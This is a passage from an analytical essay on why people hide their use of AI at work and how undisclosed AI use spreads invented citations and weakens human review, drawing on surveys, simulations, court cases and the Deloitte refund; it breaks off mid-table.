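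Zhu and Molnar found an error in the opposite direction. Their participants guessed that 42.4% of Americans had ever used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone else, but 45.7% of the participants had done so in the previous two weeks. They guessed that only 34.0% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues had ever done it. Comparing the guess about Americans with the participants' own use isn't exact either, because the participants came from an online research panel, whose members may use AI more than most people do.

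None of these three surveys measured both actual and perceived approval, so they can't show whether people misjudge how others would react to a disclosure. Purcell and colleagues came closest, because they also asked how acceptable the tools were, but they didn't ask what reaction people expected. Americans who rated other people's use found it slightly more acceptable than those who rated their own (57.6 against 52.9). If people are more lenient with others than with themselves, they might wrongly expect others to be strict with them.

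### When the fear is accurate

If evaluators think less of people who use AI, the fear of disclosing it is accurate, not pluralistic ignorance. In the experiments by Zhu and Molnar, Reif and colleagues, and Almog, evaluators generally rated AI users lower, so telling people in those experiments that they had nothing to fear would have been false.

Asking people whether they would accept a disclosure isn't enough, because they may say yes and then unknowingly rate the work lower. If 80% of staff say they don't mind AI use but they rate the same work lower when it is labelled as AI-assisted, the ratings better predict what will happen to someone who discloses.

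| | Reviewers rate labelled work lower | Reviewers rate both copies alike |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff expect a penalty** | The fear is accurate. Change how reviewers judge, or keep the disclosure from those who appraise staff | The fear is mistaken. Tell staff how reviewers responded |
| **Staff expect no penalty** | Staff who disclose will pay a price they didn't expect. Warn them and fix the reviewing first | Fear isn't the reason for silence. Look for another one |

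People who fear a penalty can also be right that it exists but wrong about its size, as Almog's workers seem to have been. Telling them the actual size would have been honest and useful.

It also matters whose approval people are guessing at. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when members of a group misjudge one another. A freelancer who misjudges her clients is wrong about a different group, so learning that other freelancers approve of AI won't help her. In the engineer's department, learning that seven colleagues accept AI use won't reassure her much if one of the other two writes her appraisal.

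Pluralistic ignorance therefore best describes cases where people still fear a penalty that has faded. Microsoft may be an example, since an AI label had no detectable effect on code reviewers' ratings there. If engineers at the company still hide AI use because they expect colleagues to think less of them, they are probably mistaken.

### How fear can outlast the penalty

A mathematical model shows how such a delay could arise. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, simulated people who choose between supporting an old norm, supporting a new one and staying silent. Each person has a private attitude, *y*, which runs from −1 (fully for the old norm) to +1 (fully for the new one). Each also has a belief about the average attitude of others, *ỹ*, on the same scale. Staying silent has a value of zero, and speaking up for the new norm has a value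 of

*b* − *c* + *k*₁*y* + *k*₂*ỹ*

Here *b* is the benefit of the new norm and *c* is how much a person loses by speaking up. The weight *k*₁ measures how much people care about acting on their own views, and *k*₂ measures how much they care about fitting in with others.

Suppose disclosing AI use is the new norm, and an engineer moderately favours it (*y* = 0.5) but believes her colleagues lean against it (*ỹ* = −0.4). With both attitudes weighted at 0.5, a benefit of 0.1 and a cost of 0.2, the value of disclosing is 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.25 − 0.2 = −0.05, so she stays silent. If she learns that her colleagues' average attitude is also 0.5, the value rises to 0.40 and she discloses. If she still misjudged her colleagues but the cost fell to 0.1, the value would be 0.05 and she would also disclose.

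In the model, people's beliefs about others' attitudes change more slowly than the attitudes themselves, even if nobody lies or stays silent. When someone changes her mind but not her behaviour, nobody else can tell, and the first few people who do change their behaviour have little effect on the average that everyone sees. In the simulations, the gap between beliefs and attitudes grows and then shrinks.

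Gavrilets and colleagues found that the gap peaks sooner and higher in "loose" cultures, which tolerate norm-breaking, and lasts longer in "tight" ones, which don't. They recommend emphasising the new norm's benefits in loose cultures and making it safer to speak up in tight ones, for example through anonymity or legal protection. If the same holds within organisations, a hospital or court with strict rules might get more from protecting people who disclose AI use than from promoting the benefits of openness.

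The model doesn't predict how long fear of disclosing AI use will last. Its assumptions about tight and loose cultures are simplified, and Gavrilets and colleagues didn't fit it to data on AI. They estimate that 500 simulation steps could represent 50 to 100 days for recycling but 10 to 40 years for attitudes to abortion. A single survey could measure the gap while it is growing or closing, so an organisation where AI use is changing quickly should repeat the approval questions, perhaps every six months.

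### Correcting the belief

Schroeder and Prentice tested a correction on first-year students at Princeton who, in their first weeks on campus, attended discussions with the groups they lived in. Some groups learned that students overestimate how comfortable their peers are with drinking, and discussed why. Other groups discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, students in the groups that learned about the misperception reported an average of 3.10 drinks a week, compared with 5.05 for the others.

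That is a fairly large difference in drinks but a modest effect size (*d* of about 0.34), and several problems weaken the evidence for it. The result was only just significant (*p* = 0.05), students reported their own drinking, and only 143 of the 452 who attended completed the follow-up. The researchers also assigned whole living groups to each kind of discussion but analyzed the students as if they were independent. Students who live together may well drink together, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

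At the follow-up, students from both kinds of discussion gave similar estimates of how comfortable the average student was with drinking. Schroeder and Prentice concluded that learning about the misperception had weakened the pressure to follow the norm without changing what students thought the norm was. If they are right, openly discussing why people don't mention AI could help even if people forget the figures.

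Larger campaigns have had mixed results. DeJong and colleagues ran a randomised trial at 18 American colleges and found less drinking where campaigns publicised the true norm, but their later trial at 14 colleges didn't reproduce the effect. Miller suggests that a correction may fail because students find it hard to believe that their peers are uneasy about drinking when drinking is central to campus life. People who do change their estimates rarely move all the way to the true figure. In the ten-person department, someone who hears that eight of the ten accept disclosure might raise her estimate from three to five or six.

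Correcting misread norms on other subjects has changed what people do as well as what they say. In Saudi Arabia, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that most young married men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Men who learned the true level of support were more willing to help their wives look for jobs. Miller also describes an Australian study of taxpayers who underestimated how strongly others supported honest tax returns. Those who were corrected claimed fewer deductions, according to their tax documents.

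The tax study may be the closest to AI disclosure, because in both cases honest people are at a disadvantage if nobody else is honest. Someone who believes that everyone else conceals AI use may feel foolish for disclosing her own. Learning that most colleagues want honest disclosure could reduce that feeling, though it would help more if they also disclosed their own use.

Correcting a misread norm often changes attitudes and intentions more easily than difficult behaviour. *Diversity and inclusion have greater support than most Americans think* (Isenberg and Brauer, 2024) reports that 82% of participants in one study agreed with statements supporting diversity, while the average guess was 55%. That gap of 27 points fell to 13 in a sample designed to represent the US population, so its size depends partly on who takes part and which statements are used. In two further studies, participants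 who saw poll results showing majority support became more supportive and said they were more willing to confront discrimination, but Isenberg and Brauer did not measure whether they did so.

Miller describes a study in which students learned that they had misjudged how much risky sex their peers were having. Afterwards, men reported using condoms more and women reported having fewer partners, but neither group talked more with their partners about safe sex. Telling a manager about AI use can also be an awkward conversation, which is another reason to ask about it on a form.

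People may also stay silent because they fear one harsh reaction more than they value several friendly ones. In the ten-person department, seven of the engineer's nine colleagues would accept her disclosure. If one of the nine, picked at random, reviews her report, the chance of a hostile reviewer is 2 in 9, or about 22%. But if three of them review it, the chance that at least one is hostile is

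1 − (7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7) ≈ 58%

Before the correction, she believed only two colleagues would accept the disclosure, so she would have expected at least one hostile reader among any three. The correction lowers the risk she perceives from 100% to 58%, which may still be too high for her. A rule requiring every reviewer to give a reason for marking down disclosed AI use could help her more than a better estimate of her colleagues' views.

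### Publishing acceptance instead of use

Publishing the share of staff who use AI is a poor way to encourage disclosure, even though the figure is easy to collect and often surprisingly high. Staff who read that nine in ten colleagues use AI, for example, don't learn what happens to people who admit it. If hardly any reports mention AI, staff can also infer that most users say nothing, which could make concealment look normal.

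Telling people how common AI use is can have other effects too. People who have avoided AI may feel pressure to start using it, even for work it does badly. Contractor and Reyes warn that treating academic dishonesty as inevitable could lead students who would have used AI responsibly to break the rules because "everyone else is doing it". Reviewers who learn that AI use is common may also become more suspicious of all unlabelled work, including work done without AI.

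Telling people how many of their colleagues accept AI use directly addresses the fear of being judged for it. The department could write, "Eight of the ten of us would think no less of a colleague who said that a model drafted a background chapter." If reviewers gave similar ratings to copies with and without an AI label, the department could add that result, provided the test was large enough to detect a penalty that matters. It should name the kind of AI use, because people may assume a general statement covers an agent writing the whole report.

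Miller argues that people accept a correction more readily when they also hear how they came to be wrong. The department could explain that nobody has seen a disclosure because even people who would welcome one have been keeping quiet. Staff could then discuss the result, as the Princeton students did, instead of just reading it in an email.

If the survey finds that only three of the ten would accept disclosure, publishing the figure would confirm people's fears. Withholding it and urging everyone to be open would be worse, because people who followed the advice would be penalised for it. The department would do better to find out what the other seven object to. They may dislike any use of AI, or they may only want to know that someone checked the work.

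### Leaders who disclose first

Leaders can show that disclosure is acceptable by disclosing their own AI use, as Atlassian recommends. This is likely to help because visible members have a disproportionate influence on what people think a group believes, and department heads are among the most visible. Schroeder and Prentice cite Asch's conformity research, in which even one dissenter sharply reduced the pressure to conform.

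Miller describes an experiment in which De Souza and Schmader corrected men's beliefs about how other men viewed standing up for women. The correction wasn't enough to make the men intervene when a woman faced sexism, but seeing someone else intervene seemed to make them far more comfortable doing so. The experiment wasn't about leaders or AI, so it is only indirect evidence that a manager's disclosure would encourage others.

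Lütz and Wardil (2024), in *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance*, modelled what happens when every group starts out silent. Members take turns, and each either acts on their own inclination or imitates the others. The chance that an imitator speaks up is

(*n* ÷ *G*)^(1 − *γ*)

where *n* is the number who have already spoken, *G* is the size of the group, and *γ* is the influence of an early minority. If nobody has spoken, the chance is zero, so an imitator never goes first. Once one person in a group of 20 has spoken, the next imitator follows with a probability of 22% when *γ* is 0.5 and 74% when it is 0.9. A first speaker with more influence therefore makes a large difference, and a leader may have more influence than most.

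In the model, too much imitation leaves everyone permanently silent, because hardly anyone acts on their own inclination. Groups also start each meeting silent, so people who spoke up at the last one have to do it again. If workplaces are at all similar, a head of department who mentions his AI use once at a staff meeting won't achieve much. He would do better to disclose it in every report he writes with AI, where colleagues will see it when deciding what to put in their own.

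His example is still weaker evidence for a junior engineer than for another manager. She may reasonably think his position protects him, especially since the Microsoft reviewers rated the same code lower when its author had a junior title. She would learn more from seeing how he responds when a junior colleague discloses AI use. If he approves a report that says a model drafted a chapter, and asks only how the author checked it, the whole department can see how he handles disclosure.

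An organisation with many teams can test whether leaders who disclose their own AI use change what their staff do. It could randomly choose half of the team leaders to start disclosing now and ask the rest to start three months later. Comparing the two groups of teams before the second group starts would show whether staff disclose more and whether they expect a better reaction. Leaders should describe only real AI use, because staff who think the boss wants to see AI may start to exaggerate their own. Before the test, the organisation should check that these leaders don't mark down work labelled as involving AI. Otherwise the leaders would be encouraging junior staff to take a risk that they don't face themselves.

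## What hidden AI use does to records of origin and to responsibility

Whatever someone's reason for not disclosing AI use, the people who later rely on the work don't know where it came from. This may not matter while the work is sound. But when someone finds an error, they need to know where else to look for errors and whom to ask, and hidden AI use makes both harder to find out.

### One passage in three documents

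Suppose a model drafts the background chapter of the engineer's pump report. It writes that pumps of this type normally run for 12 years between overhauls, and cites a maintenance study that doesn't exist. The engineer misses the error and doesn't mention the model. A year later, a consultant advising a nearby town cites her report for the 12-year figure, and the town puts off an overhaul on the consultant's advice.

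The error is harder to spot in the second document than in the first, because anyone who checks the consultant's citation will find a real report by an engineer, while a search for the maintenance study would have failed. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of human review, explains that readers who know a statement's source can tell how someone arrived at it, for example by measurement, expert judgment or speculation. The town's staff would probably take the 12-year figure for an engineer's judgment, although nobody had judged or measured anything.

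If a pump fails after nine years, the town can still disprove the figure given for its lifespan by checking the manufacturer's manual, but other corrections depend on knowing that a model wrote the sentence.

| Correction | With a record of what the model wrote | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Find other errors in the report | Check every source in the background chapter | Recheck the whole report, or fix only this sentence |
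| Find the same fault in other reports | Check the reports that used the same model | Recheck every report, or none |
| Weigh other evidence for the figure | Discount a second report that the same model drafted | Count the two reports as independent |
| Prevent a repeat | Change how engineers check a model's drafts | Tell the engineer to be more careful |

The department could still find most of the errors by rechecking every report. But if it issued 200 reports that year and a model drafted parts of 40, a record of which ones would leave only 40 to recheck. Without that record, the department will probably fix only the sentence that someone complained about.

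False material does spread between documents in this way. In 2025, lawyers in a securities lawsuit cited a federal judge's opinion that contained invented quotations, which the judge later traced to an intern's use of ChatGPT. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that the lawyers who cited the opinion agreed to withdraw the citation after the opposing lawyers pointed out some of the errors. The town in the example has no opponent with a reason to check its consultant's footnotes.

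Invented sources have also been used to support government policy. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told every grantee in its teen pregnancy programme to teach "body literacy". According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), the funding notices cited seven articles in support. Two didn't exist, and three credited real authors with articles in journals that had never published them. A lawyer for the organisations suing HHS discovered this by checking each citation. In August, Judge Christopher Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred AI use from the pattern of errors, but that pattern can't show what else in the notices a model may have written.

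Expert review doesn't reliably stop invented references. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably hallucinated.

### Undisclosed AI in newspapers and novels

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran a detector called Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers had published online that summer. Pangram labelled 9.1% of them as partly or fully AI-generated. The researchers then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. They found that 193 of the articles didn't disclose any AI use and that 186 of the newspapers had no public policy on AI. Some of this use may have been harmless, since 43% of all flagged articles mixed human and AI writing and the detector can't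 show what the AI did in them.

Russell and colleagues also checked the facts in 100 articles labelled fully AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a made-up quote or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. AI may not explain the whole difference. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 but only 1.7% at larger ones, and small papers may have fewer editors to catch mistakes of any kind. The comparison also doesn't show that disclosure would have prevented the errors, because a newspaper can disclose AI use and still not check the article.

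An honest reporter may publish AI text without knowing it. One article that Pangram classified as human-written included a quote that seemed to be AI-generated, and the reporter had probably received it that way. The reporter could truthfully tell readers "I used no AI", but they would still be mistaken about the quote's origin. Newspapers would need to ask the people they quote and their guest writers about AI use, as well as their own staff. At three national newspapers, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to be flagged for AI use, and most writers of the flagged opinion pieces were occasional contributors.

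*Is This Book AI-Generated?* audited 14,419 self-published novels using a detector and Amazon sales records. None of the books with substantial amounts of detected AI text disclosed AI use, and these books took top sales ranks from books with no detected AI text.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Hidden AI use can also confuse the people who have to answer for an error. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations. The department has released letters that show what happened after Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025.

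On 22 August a journalist told the department that a welfare academic had found serious errors in the references. The references included two works attributed to a legal scholar, who confirmed that neither existed. Deloitte apologised to the department and described the errors as poorly transcribed citations. On 2 September Deloitte told a different department, Finance, that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors.

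The employment department replied that nobody had told it AI was the cause. Deloitte acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to help analyse computer code, so it knew AI was involved in the project, but it did not know AI was involved in the part that went wrong. A form with only a yes-or-no question about whether Deloitte had used AI would not have helped.

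The department demanded the final instalment back, A$97,587.11 or about 22% of the contract, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded it. In a letter from its chief executive, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for not following "appropriate review and oversight processes". It still stood by the report's findings.

The correction was vague about what had happened. In *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, Tadros and Karp (2025) found that the corrected version deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. The department's web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) mentions "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" but not AI. Deloitte's letter about the changes says it added the agreed use of AI on computer code to the report's methodology, but leaves out the use of AI on citations.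 A reader of the corrected report could therefore get the same incomplete picture that the department had at the start.

### Invented citations in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that it grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December. Vaquill (2026) reports that it listed 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. The database grew by about three cases a day over the first period and five a day over the second.

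These figures don't measure how often lawyers file invented citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database generally covers only cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it misses inventions that nobody noticed. Some of the growth may also come from courts and opposing lawyers looking harder. eDiscovery Today doubts this, because few cases from earlier years have come to light, but people rarely check the citations in a case after it has ended.

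Opposing lawyers often discover what the AI invented, and the lawyer who signed the filing usually answers for it. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer whose false citations led a judge to end the case. In October 2026 the judge also ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use. Another judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

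This safeguard could weaken if both sides rely on AI and neither checks its output. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that in June a judge removed the lawyers on both sides of one dispute.

### Two judges and their staff

AI use can also stay hidden inside the office that signs the work. In June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyer wrote to him on 22 July that his opinion misstated the outcomes of three cases and contained quotes that didn't appear in the decisions it cited. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day but didn't explain the cause until an October letter, after Senator Chuck Grassley asked about AI. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research "without authorization, without disclosure", and that his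 office had released an early draft by mistake. He had banned such use, but only verbally.

Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that Wingate's order of 20 July 2025 named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and cited declarations from four people who may not exist. The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later. The court replaced the order and called the mistakes "clerical". In a letter that October, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order and that the draft had not gone through the usual review.

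The replacement order still cited a case that didn't exist, although the news site Mississippi Today had questioned the citation that month. Whoever prepared the replacement may have fixed only the errors the state's lawyers had listed. Knowing that AI had helped with the draft would have been a good reason to look up every citation.

Both judges also removed their original orders from public view so that nobody would cite them. That was a sensible aim, but removing the orders hid the evidence of what had gone wrong. The appeals court that later examined Wingate's order called itself "lucky" that the state's lawyers had attached a copy to another filing. The judges could have prevented citation and kept the evidence public by leaving the originals in place, clearly marked as withdrawn.

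On 22 October 2026 the appeals court overturned a later injunction that Wingate had issued against the same law, and gave the case to another judge. It didn't punish Wingate, but the law's challengers lost their protection. ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026) reported that the law could take effect unless they won a rehearing. AI was one reason for the ruling, but the court also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent.

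### Nobody can explain it, or the signer doesn't know

Accountability can fail because nobody can explain the work, as when the engineer forwards an agent's report unread. Disclosure may alert people to this problem, but it doesn't solve it. Someone has to study the report well enough to defend it before the department sends it out. Software reviewers seem to recognise the risk. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, twice as many said they would pause a review over unclear ownership when AI had written the code.

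Accountability can also fail because the person who signs doesn't know that someone below them used AI. The intern in Neals's office might have known exactly which parts of the research came from ChatGPT, but Neals had no reason to ask. Disclosure does help here, if it happens each time the work changes hands. If the head of department has to declare AI use in a report to the city, and his engineers haven't told him about theirs, he can make a false declaration in good faith.

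Neals put his ban in writing and strengthened his review process, while Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, with printed copies of all the cited cases attached. The printouts will expose an invented case even if no one admits to using AI, but a ban depends on staff obeying it. Interim guidance for the federal courts is looser than either judge's policy. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* says it advises people using AI to consider whether to disclose it.

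### Is a signature enough?

One could object that a document's origin doesn't matter because whoever signs it is responsible for it. Wingate wrote that it was his job to ensure the accuracy of the cases he cited. A lawyer who files an invented citation fails in the same duty whether the citation came from a model, a junior colleague or a faulty memory. Relying on signatures also spares honest people the disclosure penalty, and nobody has to work out which texts involved AI.

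The objection is mostly right about blame. The lawyers paid, and Deloitte gave a refund, though no one had established which sentences a model had written. But by then the errors had already reached a court or a government. The Washington Times (2025) points out that both judges had signed their rulings. Being responsible for the rulings gave them a reason to check the drafts, but no indication that these drafts needed more checking than usual.

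That information is valuable because reviewers have limited time. Naito expresses the limit as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of documents, *L* is the time needed to review each one properly, and *C* is the time reviewers have. If the head of department receives 20 reports a month and each takes two hours to check, he needs 40 hours. If he has only 20, he can check half of them properly, and making him sign all 20 doesn't give him any more time. Naito borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position, who takes the blame without having real control.

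The newspaper audit gives a rough idea of how much knowing an article's origin helps an editor find errors. Suppose an editor receives 1,000 articles in the proportions that Russell and colleagues found, leaving out those that mix human and AI writing. About 55 would be fully AI-generated, and 22 of these would contain a hallucinated claim. About 47 of the other 945 would also contain one. If the editor had time to check only 55 articles, she would find 22 of the 69 faulty ones by checking those that AI wrote, but only about four by choosing at random.

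This advantage depends on AI-written articles containing more errors than the rest, a difference that may shrink as models improve. It would also disappear if AI wrote nearly everything, because the label would no longer single out the riskier articles. Reviewers would then need to know which parts a person had checked. Naito adds that when nobody can verify disclosures at scale, reviewers still have to treat every submission as possibly AI-generated.

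A signature works best when the signer can easily check the facts. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to court rules that requires filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist. A lawyer who does this will catch an invented case wherever it came from. Judgments, such as whether the pump report was right to discount earlier breakdowns, are harder to check.

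### Suspicion of people who used no AI

Hidden AI use also harms people who don't use AI. If everyone who used it disclosed it, a work without a label would be reliably human. If hardly anyone does, the absence of a label means very little. Where *u* is the share of authors who use AI and *d* is the share of those users who disclose it, the chance that an unlabelled work involved AI is

*u*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *ud*)

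Suppose 30% of authors use AI. If 90% of them disclose it, about 4% of unlabelled works involved AI. If only 5% disclose it, the figure is about 29%. Readers then have more reason to suspect an author who used no AI, because other authors didn't disclose their use.

Some readers already make false accusations of AI authorship. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers, and a language model flagged 38 of the reviews for suspecting AI authorship. Two of the accused books came out in 2018 and 2019, years before ChatGPT, yet one reviewer said a book "read like copied from ChatGPT". These readers seem to have been using "AI" to mean writing they found generic.

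Two false accusations don't show how often such reviewers are wrong, because nobody established how the other books were written. Some reviewers had firmer grounds for suspicion, such as AI-generated pictures or an author who didn't seem to exist. But of the 36 flagged reviews that made an accusation, seven offered no evidence.

The study found no sign that suspicion hurt sales. The accused books had a median rank of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, compared with 7.0 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the study covered only current bestsellers, so it would have missed any book that suspicion had pushed off the list. It also doesn't show that hidden AI use caused the suspicion, since some readers might have made the same complaint even if every AI user had disclosed their use.

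Detector errors can also lead to false accusations. Russell and colleagues found an error rate of 0.1% on opinion articles from before December 2022. At that rate, a detector would wrongly flag about 170 of the human-written articles in their newspaper sample. A reporter or novelist who used no AI can answer an accusation with dated drafts and notes, but only if she kept them.

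## What hidden AI use does to human review

Reviewers decide how to check a piece of work partly by who or what they think made it. If an author hides AI involvement, reviewers will check the work as though a person had done it. This does more harm if they would have found more errors had they known. Reviewers can hide AI use too, so approved work may have been checked less than it appears.

### What reviewers say they do differently

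Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners, asking matching questions about code changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. When asked to compare the two directly, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes, 27.6% said they required about the same, and 11.3% said they required less.

The practitioners would also handle remaining doubt differently depending on whether a person or AI wrote the change. One question described a change that was probably fine but included a part the reviewer couldn't verify in the time available. If a person had written it, 19.4% would block it until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 43.9% if AI had written it. The share who would approve the change and note the uncertainty was 19.8% for a person's work and 5.5% for AI's. So if 100 such reviewers had this doubt about an AI-written change they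 thought a person had written, about 24 fewer would block it than if they had known.

Reviewers also rely on different evidence when AI wrote the code. For human-written code, 41.0% said that tests of the risky behaviour most often convinced them to approve, and 28.5% said that their own reasoning through the critical cases did. For AI-written code, the figures were 23.8% and 55.2%. Yet more reviewers would run or inspect the tests for AI-written code (65.0% against 52.1%). It is consistent to check the tests more but find them less convincing, because when a model writes both the code and the tests, the same error about a requirement can appear in both. Reviewers didn't report using more methods for AI-written code. If they don't know that AI wrote the code, they may therefore do as much checking but rely too much on tests that prove little.

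*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports the shares of the same practitioners who said they were likely or very likely to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed its automated tests.

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clean-up | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
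| Reorganised code that should behave as before | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that handles several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap is widest for reorganised code. Automated tests may not reveal every side effect, so reviewers have to take the author's word that nothing else has changed. They trust hardly anyone's word on security-sensitive code, so learning that AI wrote it lowers their trust less. This suggests that hidden AI use weakens review most where reviewers normally rely on trust, which isn't necessarily where an error would be most dangerous. In the pump report, the head of department might read the final recommendation closely whoever wrote it, but accept the engineer's tidied maintenance data because she has always been careful.

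These practices are self-reported, and the survey may exaggerate the differences. The question about human-written code always came first, on the same page, which invited respondents to compare the two. The AI version of the acceptance question also asked about additional human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the gaps in the table as upper bounds on the effect of authorship.

Evidence of what reviewers do is mixed. The same paper describes an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code, and a study by Duma and colleagues in which many AI-generated changes received no review. Lack of time may partly explain why reviewers don't always check code as closely as they intend to. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and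 colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers and a survey of 2,590 at a large software company. Developers said that AI-assisted authoring had increased the burden on reviewers, which could lead to tiredness and to shallow or skipped reviews.

Reviewers also use what they know about a work's origin to decide what feedback to give. Some practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues had stopped writing long, educational comments on what looked like unedited AI output, though they still helped genuine newcomers. If the engineer hides her AI use, her head of department may spend an hour explaining to her how to weigh earlier breakdowns. If a model also writes her next report and the mistake recurs, he may conclude that she ignores advice.

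Reviewers don't always use the information well. In the same survey, 13.4% said they now review AI-written changes last. An author who needs a quick approval therefore has a reason to hide AI use, even if nobody would think less of her for using it.

### Does a label improve the checking?

Reviewers who demand more evidence don't necessarily find more errors. Two experiments tested whether knowing that AI was involved improves the result of a review, and their findings conflict.

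Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 participants, most of them students, three small programs containing code from the AI tool GitHub Copilot. The researchers had prompted Copilot so that it would introduce bugs, 12 in all. They told 14 participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other 14 nothing about its origin. Participants had 20 minutes per program to find and repair the bugs. Those who were told about Copilot succeeded with 57.7% of them (about seven), compared with 44.6% (about five) for the others. Of the 14 who were told nothing, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised AI had written the code.

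The informed participants' better results took more work. They reported greater effort, and eye tracking showed they spent longer looking closely at the screen. They also seemed to search through the code more, for example by jumping to where a function was defined, though that difference could more easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment. Each of the 385 participants reviewed a set of code changes and accepted or rejected a suggested revision. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether a label attributed the suggestion to a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on how often people accepted wrong revisions or rejected correct ones. People accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex.

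Tang and colleagues compared an AI label with no label, while Singh and colleagues compared it with a human label. That difference probably doesn't explain their conflicting results. Most people who saw no label hadn't thought of AI, so they were in much the same position as people who saw a human label.

The difference between the tasks is a more likely explanation. Every program in the smaller study contained faults, and participants had time to look for them, so extra effort could improve their results. Suspicion could do little to hurt those results, because the researchers counted only repaired bugs, not sound code rewritten needlessly. In the larger study, people made a single decision to accept or reject. If the label had merely made them more suspicious, they should have accepted fewer wrong revisions and rejected more correct ones. The experiment found neither, so the label doesn't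 seem to have changed people's standards much.

The label may also have been more informative in the smaller study. The comments in each program had served as prompts for Copilot, so participants who knew this could compare the request with the code Copilot produced. Tang and colleagues conclude that the informed group concentrated more on the prompts. Their eye-tracking figures seem to conflict with that, since the informed group spent more time on code relative to comments (a ratio of 0.233, compared with 0.179).

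Experience with AI could also matter. Twenty of the 28 participants had never used Copilot before, whereas developers in 2026 may already treat any suggestion as possibly AI-written. That would fit the Microsoft experiment, where an AI label didn't change engineers' ratings of the code.

Finally, chance may account for some of the difference. With 14 people per group, the smaller study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was very large (a *d* of about 1.1), and its main result was only just significant (*p* = 0.04). Significant results from small studies tend to overstate the effect. If Singh and colleagues divided their participants evenly between the labels, they could reliably have detected a fall in wrong acceptances from 50% to about 36%, but might have missed a fall to 45%.

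On this evidence, a bare "AI wrote this" label can't be relied on to improve checking. A label seems more likely to help when reviewers have time to act on it and it identifies what to check, like the engineer's note that she hadn't tested a model's failure analysis on the older pumps. Testing this would require comparing how reviewers check both sound and faulty work with no label, a bare label and a detailed one. Rahman and colleagues propose a similar comparison between labels alone and packages of evidence about the change.

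### When the reviewer hides AI use

A second reader may notice what the first one missed, but that becomes less likely if both rely on the same model. Suppose the engineer asks a model to check her cost calculations. The head of department, short of time, pastes the report into the same model, asks it to look for errors and approves the report when it finds none. The city sees two approvals and assumes that two people checked the figures.

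If each check misses a share *p* of the errors, the share that gets past both is

joint miss rate = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two checks' misses. It is 0 if a miss by one says nothing about whether the other will miss the same error, and 1 if they always miss the same ones. With *p* at 20%, the results are:

| Correlation between misses | Errors that get past both checks |
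|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
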